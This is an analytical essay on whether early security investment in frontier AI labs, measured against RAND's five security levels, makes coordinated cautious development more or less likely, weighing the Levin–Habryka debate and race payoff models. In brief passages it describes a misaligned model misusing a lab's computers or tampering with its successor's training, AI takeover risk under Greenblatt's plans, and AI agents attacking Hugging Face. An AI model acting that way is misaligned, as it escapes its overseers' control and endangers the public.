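# Whether early security investments undermine coordinated cautious AI development

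## What is being protected, and what a cautious strategy would involve

The companies that build the most advanced AI models hold files and technical knowledge that competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services want. They can protect these to very different standards, and the highest standards are expensive, slow research down and take years to put in place. Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI want developers to start on the highest standards now, because they think a developer whose work leaks to its rivals can never safely slow down. Others who fear the same catastrophes come close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that a developer that can secure its work has more to gain from racing and less reason to make a deal.

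Suppose a laboratory's present models are valuable, but the theft of one would cause only a commercial loss. The laboratory must decide how its best infrastructure engineers will spend the next year. They could work on keeping out the most capable states, or they could work on research, including safety research, and return to security when the laboratory's models are dangerous enough to require it. Waiting is appealing because much of what the engineers built this year would protect models that few people will want to steal in two years.

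Developers that wait cannot get this kind of protection quickly. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* that no developer could then reach the highest level of protection and that some of the work might take years. It advised developers expecting to move up several levels quickly to start the slow work early, alongside the easier work. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk he gave after leaving the security team at the AI company Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) gave figures of up to five years for the research and perhaps a third of an AI company's budget for the cost, though he vouched for neither. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends a government effort over two to three years, covering hardware, software, people, facilities and operations, so that the highest level is at least available as an option.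 Early security investment means paying for such protection before a developer's models are dangerous enough to make it indispensable.

### Weights, secrets and computers

A laboratory has three things to protect. The first is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware. The second is its algorithmic secrets, which are its staff's unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. The third is its computers, which an intruder may want to use without stealing data.

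Weights are worth stealing because they give a thief a trained model without paying to develop it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To use a stolen model, the thief needs its architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and hardware to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The developer's safeguards also do not survive the theft. Ladish reports that his research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

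Two facts make a leading model's weights easier to protect: they fill terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read them. Researchers and customers need the model's answers, which they can get without access to the file. So a developer can keep the copies on a few machines, let staff reach them only through an interface that will not release the file, and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who captured the whole channel would need about 230 days to copy them. It is unclear whether real laboratories could work under such a limit. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would disrupt little work, while others called them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

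No such limit works for algorithmic secrets, because many of them are small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the report on weights, lists among them new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. A single method may exist at once in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who devised it. A secret's value seems to have little to do with how hard it is to steal. Participants in the report's workshop pointed out that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was the kind of idea that could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

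The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what their job requires. Compartmentalisation strong enough to resist a capable state would involve isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does, because protecting information that people share in conversation requires interfering with those conversations.

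Stolen weights are a finished system that a thief can run immediately, but they become outdated when the next model appears. A stolen training method is of no use by itself, but a rival with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model it builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold saving each year. At that rate, a rival that stole methods worth a ninefold saving would gain about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. It would gain less if it was about to discover those methods anyway, and some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks.

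A company can protect its weights more strongly than its secrets. It might guard the weights against state hackers and the secrets only against common criminals, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. However, a developer that wants to keep its secrets must also secure its weights, because weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

The computers need a third kind of protection. Someone who takes control of a laboratory's machines can run its best model on one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world, give it tasks that the company would forbid, or tamper with the training of its successor. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to move the model out of the building. Laboratories can guard against it by controlling who may start a job and keeping a reliable record of what is running, using approval by more than one person,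 close monitoring, and logs that an intruder cannot alter. The unauthorised user could be a foreign spy, an employee, an executive or, under misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), the model itself.

RAND's 2024 report includes several of these controls, but as ways to prevent the theft of model weights. It sets aside tampering and the misuse of legitimate access as separate problems. Misuse of legitimate access overlaps with theft, however, because a customer can ask a model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among the routes of theft.

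### RAND's five security levels

When people in this debate call a laboratory secure, they usually mean that it meets a certain level on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection that should stop the matching class of attacker. RAND also proposed a minimum set of measures for each level, and the table lists a few of them.

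| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of the protection involved |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target | Login with more than one proof of identity; commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
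| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; safeguards equal to those for Top Secret material; eight independent layers |

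Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, so a company at SL2 may follow all ordinary good practice and still have no defence against an employee who holds a grudge or has been bribed by a competitor. At SL4, designers stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, which may mean changing how data centres are built. At SL5, model weights are also kept on a network with no outside connection, except where the model is serving users, and security takes priority over keeping the service running.

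RAND defines an SL5 system as one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations, so the common description of SL5 as "state-proof" claims too much. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), part of the work to turn SL5 into a usable standard for data centres, likewise says only that such a system "could plausibly thwart" them. People also agree more about the attackers than about what would stop them. Some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others held that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation.

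Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government stealing in secret, and RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect itself against intelligence services using state power in their own country. A high level on the scale is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is safe from its own government, and it is no evidence of what the laboratory's leaders will do with the model.

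### Plans A to D, and Plan S

In a coordinated cautious strategy, the main developers or states agree to slow the most dangerous AI work and check that the others do too. This checking, called verification, lets one party confirm what another is doing with its chips and models without having to trust it. How much caution is possible depends on how many powerful people want it, and *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by that support. An abstract of the post gives the time for safety work under each strategy.

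Plan A requires the most political will. States cooperate closely and use about 10 years to invest heavily in safety while AI systems grow more capable slowly and under control. Under Plan B, there is no such agreement, but the US government secures a lead of 1 to 3 years over its nearest competitor and devotes it to concentrated safety work. Plan C depends on one company that is 2 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. It uses those months to work on misalignment and tries to get quickly, and perhaps untidily, to the point where it can hand further work to AI systems.

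In Plan D, even the company is mostly unconvinced. A small team inside it has a limited share of the computing power and tries to get useful safety research out of the models before a hopefully safe handover. The abstract gives no number of months for Plan D, and a team with so little backing could count on almost none. Plan E is a step below, with hardly anyone making a dedicated effort, and the task is to create some political will.

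Greenblatt puts the risk that AI systems take over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's untestable judgements, but if safety research needs time, it is hard to dispute that the risk is lower under Plan A. Given how likely he thinks each situation is, he would put most effort into improving Plans C and D rather than have everyone work on Plan A.

Only Plan A is fully a coordinated cautious strategy. Its ten years depend on the parties keeping their agreement, whereas the months or years in Plans B and C depend on someone having a lead. Arguments about security often conflate these two kinds of time, but a measure that protects a company's six-month lead may do little for a treaty, or may even hinder it.

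The best-known detailed example of the treaty is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's blog post on it, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the scenario's Plan A as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fearing that the other will cut corners. *AI 2040* also names a more drastic option, Plan S, which would shut down large-scale AI research altogether. Security would still matter under Plan S, because trained models and known methods would outlast the shutdown, and a covert project (a hidden AI programme run in breach of the agreement) that began from stolen weights would advance while everyone else had stopped.

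### Three routes from security to caution

Early security investment could make a coordinated cautious strategy more or less likely by changing the value of winning a race to develop AI. If nobody can copy the winner's work, the winner keeps more of the gains from coming first, and those who come second get less. The size of this gap affects how much each side would risk in a race and what terms it would accept to call it off.

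Security could also change what rivals know about each other. Measures that prevent theft may also block a rival who only wants to learn how far the work has progressed or whether the other side is keeping its word. For that reason, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, treats access to information as a separate decision, covering who may see algorithmic secrets, who gets live access to data centres, and who learns about ongoing experiments and how soon.

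Finally, security affects how much time is available for safety work. A theft can wipe out a developer's lead, and with it the months the developer might have spent on safety. But security also takes time, because it occupies skilled engineers and slows all research, including safety research.

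## The case that early security makes caution possible

A developer can justify slowing down only if it is confident that nobody will overtake it in the meantime. It can't easily be confident of this if a rival has a copy of its best model, because the rival can use the copy to build something better while the developer is testing. Most people who want early security for the sake of caution start from this argument.

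Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, put numbers to the argument in a thread of his short posts on the forum LessWrong, where he writes in a personal capacity as tlevin. He was answering a sceptic who doubted that protecting models from theft would calm a race at all.

### Levin's two-party example

X and Y are rival companies or countries. X has a model that can automate about 90% of AI research and development. At full speed, X could use it to train a much better model in four months, then use that model to train a basically superintelligent one (far more capable than any human) in another four. Neither side is certain of these times. X is 80% confident that each step will take it between two and eight months. Y knows less about X's work, so its range for each step is wider, from one month to 16.

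Suppose first that Y has X's weights and that X knows it. Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step takes it about 20 months. On these central estimates, X wins easily, reaching superintelligence in eight months while Y takes 40. But X cannot see into Y's project, so Levin reasons that it must allow for Y taking anywhere from five months to 80, and five months is less than X needs at full speed. Y can also imagine winning. Each side fears that the other's victory would mean something like conquest, and neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to use half its computing power for safety. Under these conditions, X cannot safely give up any time.

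Now suppose X has kept its weights secure. Y must first build its own comparable model, which would take about 18 months (range 12 to 24). Even if Y takes only 12 months, X has 17 months, including the five from before, for work that takes eight at full speed. Levin concludes that X could spend more than half its computing power on safety. X would also have 17 months instead of five to negotiate with Y, develop verification methods and work out how to share benefits and power.

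"More than half" is about right on the example's assumptions. If speed is proportional to computing power, X needs 8/17 of its machines to finish in 17 months, which leaves 53% for safety. But if X's steps take eight months each, the slow end of its range, it needs all its machines for 16 of the 17 months and can spare almost none of them for safety.

### How far the figures hold up

Levin's ranges are for a single step, but Y needs two to reach superintelligence. He treats five months, the fast end of Y's range for one step after a theft, as the time X can count on before Y gets there. Counting both steps, X has at least ten months after a theft and 22 without one. Even these figures are pessimistic, since Y would have to complete both steps in the shortest time in its range. The correction makes theft look less disastrous, because with ten months X could expect to finish first and still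 give a fifth of its computing power to safety.

Another reason to think the example overstates Y's chances after a theft is that both sides would start from the same model. A technical difficulty that delayed X would probably delay Y too, and Y has fewer chips to help it get past the difficulty. To win, Y would have to find a shortcut that X missed. X's leaders might still fear that Y would find one, and the example depends on what they fear.

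Neither point changes the 12 months that X gains by keeping its weights secure, because all of that gain comes from the time Y needs to build its own model. The value of security in this example therefore depends almost entirely on how long that takes.

This matters when Y is stronger. Levin does not say how the rebuilding time would change if Y had half of X's computing power, but it seems unlikely to stay the same. The table shows how many months X could count on before Y reached superintelligence, first if rebuilding still took 12 months, and then if Y's extra chips shortened it proportionally, to about five months. X needs eight months at full speed.

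| Y's computing power | Y has X's weights | Y must rebuild, in at least 12 months | Y must rebuild, and extra chips speed this up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of X's, counting one step | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| A fifth of X's, counting both steps | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| Half of X's, counting one step | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Half of X's, counting both steps | 4 | 16 | 9 |

Against a rival with half its chips, then, X might keep its weights perfectly safe and still have no time to spare. Against a much weaker rival, X would have time for caution even without security. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. At that ratio, counting both steps, X would have 20 months even after a theft, and could give more than half its computing power to safety even if it kept nothing secret. Security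 would add another 12 months. Levin's argument is strongest for rivals in between, which are strong enough to be frightening once they have the weights but too weak to rebuild them quickly.

The example also leaves out competitors that don't need to steal. If another company in X's own country is three months behind through its own work, no level of security will give X 17 months. Y will also rebuild much faster if it has X's algorithmic secrets, so a developer that protects its weights but not its methods may gain far less than a year.

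X might get its 17 months and not use them for safety. It could instead run at full speed and reach superintelligence in eight months, as it would have tried to do after a theft. Security would then have done nothing about misalignment, and X would be more certain of sole control over the result. Levin sees this danger, and he is much more worried about X grabbing power if it does all this in secret. He therefore pairs security with transparency reforms that would let the world learn of X's progress almost as it happened. He hopes that the public would then regard pursuing such power without binding commitments as illegitimate, and that X would face enormous pressure.

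He says he would probably change his mind and prefer more projects to fewer if misalignment is unlikely, if AI-enabled coups and invasions are likely, or if a small lead gives no overwhelming advantage in attack. Theft would also matter less if a thief needed a vast stock of chips to cause a catastrophe with a stolen AI that can do research. Critics of early security argue that it increases the reward for winning the AI race.

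### Extreme security sooner or later

Levin compares a world where Y has the weights with one where it never gets them. Another participant in the discussion thought the real choice was when developers would have extreme security, because a government that understood what these models could do would eventually impose it.

On this view, events would probably unfold as follows without early investment in security. A company builds a model that speeds up AI research perhaps tenfold. Its security is weak, but it goes ahead for ordinary commercial reasons despite the risk of theft. China steals the model immediately. Shortly afterwards the American government locks the company down, and later models are safe from theft. But China is now doing AI research much faster, so the United States races towards AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead. The United States bears the full burden of extreme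 security, but the protection arrives just too late to prevent the theft. If it had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and the participant thought this would probably mean a longer delay before wildly superhuman AI.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that weak security will discourage companies from building dangerous models, because in the sequence the company builds the model anyway. It is a weaker reply to someone who doubts that the lockdown would work. Levin's sceptic thought that protecting weights from a capable state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security, and expected developers never to manage it. If that is right, early investment wastes money and time. If the protection is achievable but takes years, as RAND concluded, the sequence is too optimistic about what happens after the theft,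 because China could keep stealing each new model while the protection was being built. An early start would then be worth even more than the participant supposed.

The participant was sceptical that weak security would force a pause in development, especially if AI was advancing fast. A government that discovered it had a dangerous and unprotected model might have to stop while it built defences, which someone who wants a pause might see as an advantage of being unprepared. But the participant thought this pause would come too early. The best time to stop is when a developer already has AI capable of transforming research and can put it to work on safety. Stopping earlier to build defences would use up time that would have been more valuable later.

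Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July 2026 after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, recalls the same argument from debates in 2023. Some people then wanted to delay a slowdown until AI was good enough to help with alignment research (work on preventing misalignment), when even six months would provide a lot of breathing room. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks the argument has held up and that the time to slow down has come. He also warns that coordinating a slowdown takes so long that developers cannot wait for the perfect moment to begin. Security work, like diplomacy, has to start well before anyone needs it.

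About 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race* (2026) quotes. They want the world to have "the option to buy time", and they list developing security measures among the uses of that time, which puts the slowdown before the security. That order makes sense if all developers slow down together, because none of them is then relying on its lead. A developer that slows down alone does rely on its lead, so it needs the security first. Early security investment is therefore more clearly a condition of Greenblatt's Plans B and C than of an international agreement.

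### Why companies will not do this unprompted

In *Why Security Comes First*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a broader argument that does not depend on a race between two parties. Writing shortly before the second Trump administration took office, he ranks preventing theft and tampering as the highest priority in AI policy, ahead even of preventing accidents.

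His main reason is that other policies depend on security. "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place", he writes, and a regulator cannot insist on good safety practice without knowing who has the model. He thinks it is sometimes good to give everyone a technology, but a developer with strong security can still publish its weights if that seems wise, and it cannot take them back once they have leaked. This is a strong reason to keep the choice open, but it doesn't establish who should choose. People who distrust the companies or their governments may not want to give them control over access that theft would have taken away.

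Brundage also explains why companies will invest too little in security if left to themselves. The company pays for security, but much of the damage from a theft falls on its country or the whole world. A company with lax security may never learn of a theft, and if it does, the public may not. A company that pushes hard on security alone may slow its research and products and fall behind its competitors. He therefore wants companies to coordinate their security improvements so that none is disadvantaged by moving first. This complicates the idea that security comes first and cooperation follows, because on his account companies already need some cooperation, or pressure from government, to become secure.

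Undetected theft is also a problem for Levin's example. X gets its 17 months only if it is confident that Y does not have the weights, and it has no grounds for that confidence if it cannot tell whether the weights have been stolen. Detecting intrusions may therefore matter nearly as much for caution as preventing them.

In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt objected to a change that relaxed Anthropic's requirement to protect its weights against its own employees. He doubted that a company could protect itself well against criminal groups while making an exception for insiders, because these groups commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. He also pointed out that employees can most easily test their company's security by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If the company no longer tries to stop them, they lose a simple way to notice that its security is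 falling short, and a reason to complain about it.

Brundage argues for starting security work early because it is harder to speed up than safety research. AI can probably take over much of safety research, and one reasonably safe system can help make its successor safer. Secure chips, data centres and security clearances take longer to put in place than the time between two generations of models, and software cannot speed them up much. Brundage therefore concludes that a developer that has to postpone one should postpone safety research, but would prefer to do both at once.

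The argument works well for buildings and hardware. It gives much less reason to impose strict vetting or isolate researchers years in advance. These measures slow research from the day they begin, and a company could introduce some of them fairly quickly. The argument also depends on the first system being safe enough to trust with safety research. If that system is already misaligned, the developer will have postponed the safety work it most needed.

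### Imperfect security as one measure among four

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, expects less from security than Levin or Brundage do. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he lists it as one of four kinds of work that could reduce the risk of catastrophe, alongside alignment research, standards with monitoring, and an AI company that is both successful and careful. For each, he asks what a small improvement would achieve and whether a very large success could put the world in a good position even if the others went badly.

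Even small improvements in security can be useful. Karnofsky thinks that a handful of highly effective people could make a large difference, and that developers could probably make stealing model weights difficult and unreliable even for a state. If a theft took months, the delay could be long enough to matter. A thief may also not get the full benefit of the weights without the developer's surrounding software, working procedures and operating environment.

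This is a much lower standard than SL5, and it fits Levin's example better than Levin's own all-or-nothing comparison does. If X delays the theft of its current model by three months, it gains three months. But it also has to delay the theft of later models. A thief who succeeds after four months may get X's next model, and Y will then need only one more step.

Karnofsky sees little that even very large success in security would achieve by itself. The only case he offers, which he calls somewhat far-fetched, is an environment so secure that it could contain misaligned systems more capable than people. Otherwise, security is useful mainly because it helps other kinds of work. A careful company with a lead of several months could run huge amounts of automated alignment research, as long as it kept that lead. (Karnofsky discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns equity in both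 Anthropic and OpenAI.) Under a system of standards, companies might agree not to release or greatly enlarge a model that could spread by itself until outside testers had confirmed that it was secure and the company had explained why it believed the model was aligned. The system could also include retaliation for attempted theft. Security would be one of the terms of such an agreement, and companies could agree to it before any of them had finished their security work.

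### A lead for the nation

The most forceful call for early security comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His greatest worry, which is close to Levin's scenario, is that China steals a model capable of automating AI research just before that research accelerates sharply, wiping out the American lead. China may then skip safety precautions because even a few months' lead could give it a decisive military advantage, and the United States would have to race as well. Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead of one to two months would leave no margin for safety, while a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable one, including perhaps an extra six months for alignment research at the critical point.

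He puts more weight than Levin does on algorithmic secrets, and wants developers to protect them years before model weights need the same protection. He estimates that the secrets could give whoever has them the equivalent of ten to a hundred times as much computing power. The rebuilding time in Levin's example would then depend less on the theft of any particular file and more on years of earlier leaks.

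Aschenbrenner answers the complaint that security slows research by arguing that keeping 90% of American progress as a national advantage is better than keeping none. He is comparing complete protection with a total leak. If security slows research by a tenth and stops every leak, it leaves a larger national advantage whenever rivals would otherwise obtain more than a tenth of the results. If it stops only half of what would leak, the threshold rises to about 18%. Both thresholds are low enough that his argument holds unless leakage is rare or rivals cannot use what they get. He adds that developers will find a gradual increase in security much less painful than a government crackdown that starts from nothing on the eve of superintelligence, which is the lockdown in the sequence above.

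Aschenbrenner cites a precedent from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements on graphite. German scientists made an error in their own measurements, had nothing to check them against, and chose heavy water for their nuclear programme. According to Aschenbrenner, this choice doomed the German effort. The episode is a reason to think that secrecy can preserve a lead, but not that a country will use the lead to go more slowly, since the United States then built the bomb as fast as it could.

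The four men agree on much of what developers should do next, but they would disagree about what to do once it had worked. Karnofsky wants time to keep AI systems from escaping human control, and he thinks a lead helps if a careful developer holds it. Brundage wants governments and the public to be able to make decisions about AI at all, though he also expects better security to help sustain American leadership. Levin would have X use its secure months to reach terms with Y while the world watched its progress. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and a comfortable lead, among other things, makes room for safety. If China offered an agreement that required both countries to give up their advantage, Levin's argument would favour taking the offer seriously, but on Aschenbrenner's the United States would be giving up the lead that security was meant to protect.

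## The case that early security feeds the race

In Levin's example, Y has a fifth of X's computing power whether or not it can copy X's weights, and neither side's effort changes. Critics of early security doubt that effort would stay fixed. They expect a rival to spend more and take more risks if it can neither copy X's work nor look at it, and they expect X to do the same because it has more to gain.

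### What winning is worth

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extreme worlds. In one, anybody can steal any model a company trains. Training then brings no profit or military advantage, so the only people who would pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of intellectual work) would be philanthropists who thought it good for everyone. In the other, nobody can steal a model, and whoever reaches AGI first could essentially dominate everyone else, so companies and countries have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies somewhere in between, since governments could almost certainly steal from the largest developers but most private individuals could not. Each improvement in security reduces the number of people who could steal the winner's model and share in the gains, which makes racing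 more attractive.

Security also makes coming second much more frightening. A state that can copy the winner's model will soon have AGI too. If security prevents copying, the state could face a rival with AGI for much longer while having none itself.

A made-up example with two equally strong states shows how these effects combine. Each state either races or develops AI cautiously. Each values having advanced AI alone at 100, both states having it at 60, the rival alone having it at 20, and a catastrophe that ruins both at 0. If only one state races, it finishes first; otherwise, each has an even chance of finishing first. The chance of catastrophe is zero when neither races, 20% when one does and 40% when both do. These assumptions give the following expected values.

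| | Nobody can steal the winner's AI | The loser always steals it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races alone | 80 for the racer, 16 for the other | 48 each |
| Both race | 36 each | 36 each |

If theft is impossible, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 80 instead of 60 against a cautious rival, and 36 instead of 16 against a racing one. Both therefore race and get 36 each, although each would get 60 if both were cautious. If theft is certain, each state does better by being cautious, because racing adds danger and the loser steals the winner's AI anyway.

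Suppose instead that the loser steals the AI with probability p. A lone racer then expects 80 − 32p and its cautious rival expects 16 + 32p, so racing is the better choice only when p is below 62.5%. Security that cut the chance of theft from 90% to 40% would turn two cautious states into racing ones. A further cut to 10% would change neither state's choice, because both would already be racing. The prize argument is therefore strongest if fear of theft is now deterring states from racing, and much weaker if the race has begun.

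Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use similar tables to persuade states that racing is not in their interest. They doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, partly because competitors could catch up by stealing its weights. They therefore lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as each side gets when neither races, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy (the one that does better whatever the other side does). But in their table a state that races still gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, and it loses nothing by racing if its rival does not. Racing remains the safer choice, so a smaller prize is not enough by itself to make caution better. Caution is better in the example above because theft also raises the loser's payoff, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave at 0.

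The example has its own serious weakness because it stops when somebody builds the AI. In Levin's scenario, the thief takes a model that can automate research, and both sides then use it to compete for something much more powerful. Theft at that stage gives both states another chance at 100, rather than a shared prize worth 60 each, and removes the lead that might have let one of them slow down. Much of the disagreement between Levin and the critics comes from picturing theft at different stages, and a thief who could take the finished system could probably have taken its predecessors too.

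The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered both effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which covers a closely related case where developers publish their work instead of losing it to thieves. He thought that developers who expected to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lost the race would have less reason to put speed before safety, and would find it easier to cooperate. But openness would also narrow the gap between competitors, so a leader could not pause, or accept a safety measure that made its AI slower, without giving up its lead. He considered this a serious drawback for controlling advanced AI.

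He also noticed that openness does not commit a developer to sharing if the developer can end it at the critical time. Weak security has the same limit, because a state that can steal its rival's models today may still expect the rival's government to lock down the laboratory before the decisive model is built. That state then has a strong reason to race now. The prize argument works only if theft remains possible to the end and both sides believe that it will.

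The usual reply to the prize argument is that companies build models for commercial reasons and the risk of theft has not deterred them. *Hot Take* provides the best evidence for this reply. It finds it puzzling that investors had just given OpenAI $40 billion to build AGI, since the argument predicts that nobody would make such an investment when security was so poor. Bostrom's discussion of why firms invest in ideas that others are free to copy suggests an answer. Copying takes time, so the originator has an effective monopoly for a while, and it may own other assets that the idea makes more valuable. An AI company has its chips and customers, and a foreign intelligence service that copied its best model would not take its subscribers.

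This reply is convincing about companies, but it shows less about governments. A government that funds AGI to gain military superiority loses most of that advantage when its rival gets a copy, and its leaders might well hesitate if they expected that. The prize argument could therefore be right about a later national project even if it is wrong about today's laboratories. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the argument some formal support, finding that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first.

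A national project that did keep its secrets would face another danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for the United States: if espionage is possible, its adversaries may keep pace, and if it is impossible, the project may provoke them to intervene militarily. A loser that cannot copy the winner's AI could respond in worse ways than racing harder.

### What a rival cannot see

Levin was answering a sceptic, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka also makes the prize argument, but he thinks the effect of security on what rivals know matters more. If a state fears that its competitor has a decisive model and can't check by stealing it, the state will race as if the competitor has one. He guesses that things would be most stable if the major nations could get access to each other's models.

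He compares this with knowing how many nuclear warheads an opponent has. Suppose two opponents are evenly matched and their estimates of each other are right on average, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is substantially ahead. If being far behind would be terrible, a cautious government invests more to prepare for that possibility. Its opponent sees the investment and increases its own, which worries the first government further, though neither side wanted this outcome. If each could count the other's warheads, both could settle at a stable level even while planning cautiously.

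*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a more dangerous version of the same problem, in which a state has an incentive to strike first when it cannot see what its rival is doing and whoever deploys AI weapons first might gain an irreversible advantage.

Levin replied that AI models differ from warheads in three ways. Stealing a rival's model to see how good it is also gives you the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any. A country can use a better AI to develop the next one, but having more warheads hardly helps it build others faster. And Habryka assumes that each side's estimate of the other is roughly right, when companies will probably underestimate how close their rivals are to superintelligence, just as they underestimate how close they are themselves. If they do, seeing a rival's model would show them that the rival is closer than they thought, which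 might speed up the race.

Habryka accepted part of this. He agreed that theft lets more of the world's computing power be used for AI research with the best available system, which he called very scary. He was less sure that it is bad for both sides to have the same model, because so much depends on how afraid they are of losing, how pleased they would be to win, and how afraid they are of the race itself. He also expected computing power to matter more than weights or algorithms, so that a thief with few chips would still be well behind. For that reason he thought the comparison with warheads was closer than Levin did. He agreed that countries were probably underestimating AI at the time, but thought they might later overreact, as they did with COVID after reacting too little at first. Levin granted that last point.

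Levin then raised a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that is harder to answer. Once a country has several thousand warheads, more are worth almost nothing, however many its opponent has, so it can safely stop building them. But a country that steals a frightening model and does not use it to develop more advanced AI may give its opponent a huge strategic advantage. Levin thought this was probably true, but that what mattered was whether governments thought it might be. If they do, knowing that the two sides are level gives neither a reason to stop.

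Theft is also a poor way to measure a rival's progress. A thief learns only about the model it took, which may not be its rival's best and may be out of date within months. Theft is also secret. When two governments count each other's warheads by agreement, each knows what the other knows, so both can calm down together. A government that does not know it has been robbed cannot be reassured by how much its rival has learned. Habryka's argument seems to support inspection better than it supports weak security.

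One participant therefore suggested keeping the weights secure but giving rivals limited access to the model, so that they could test it without copying it. Habryka replied that rivals would find it hard to be sure that they were testing the most powerful model and that the developer had not weakened it to deceive them. He thought that if they could verify both, this would provide much of the benefit he had in mind. Another participant expected that considerable effort would produce good enough verification, and thought spies might provide it even if nobody planned that.

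The remark about spies suggests that, on Habryka's argument, some kinds of security do more harm than others. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a building stops a thief from taking terabytes of weights, but an informant can still tell a foreign government what the model can do. The strict compartmentalisation and vetting that protect algorithmic secrets would mean that far fewer informants had anything to report. If ignorance drives the race, a developer that guards its methods closely does more harm than one that guards only its weights.

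Habryka said that he really did not know whether making models harder to steal would worsen a race or ease it. Better information about rivals can also do harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that knowing too much about a rival's progress can lead developers to skimp on safety. A model that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 468* implies that faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

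### The stop that missing security might force

The arguments about the prize and about ignorance count against strong security whenever a company builds it. A third argument, which appeals to people who want a pause, counts only against building it before it is needed. Suppose a company trains a model that must not leak, but its defences could stop an ordinary criminal and not a serious intelligence service. If its own rules or its government forbid it to continue with such weak defences, it has to stop until it has built better ones. Since the strongest protection takes years to build, this forced pause could last longer than any the company would have chosen. Early investment would shorten the pause, so that if the work takes three years and the company has already done two, it stops for only one.

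The prospect of harm might also make companies hold back before they reach that point. *Hot Take* suggests that when security is obviously poor, companies may see more clearly that others would misuse a dangerous capability, and so decide not to create it. Habryka thought smaller disasters before AGI might be somewhat good, because people would rally around stopping its development, though he was confused about the secondary effects. Both ideas need the damage to be large enough to change minds but small enough to recover from, and nobody can control how large it will be.

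Anthropic once had a rule that could have forced such a stop. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

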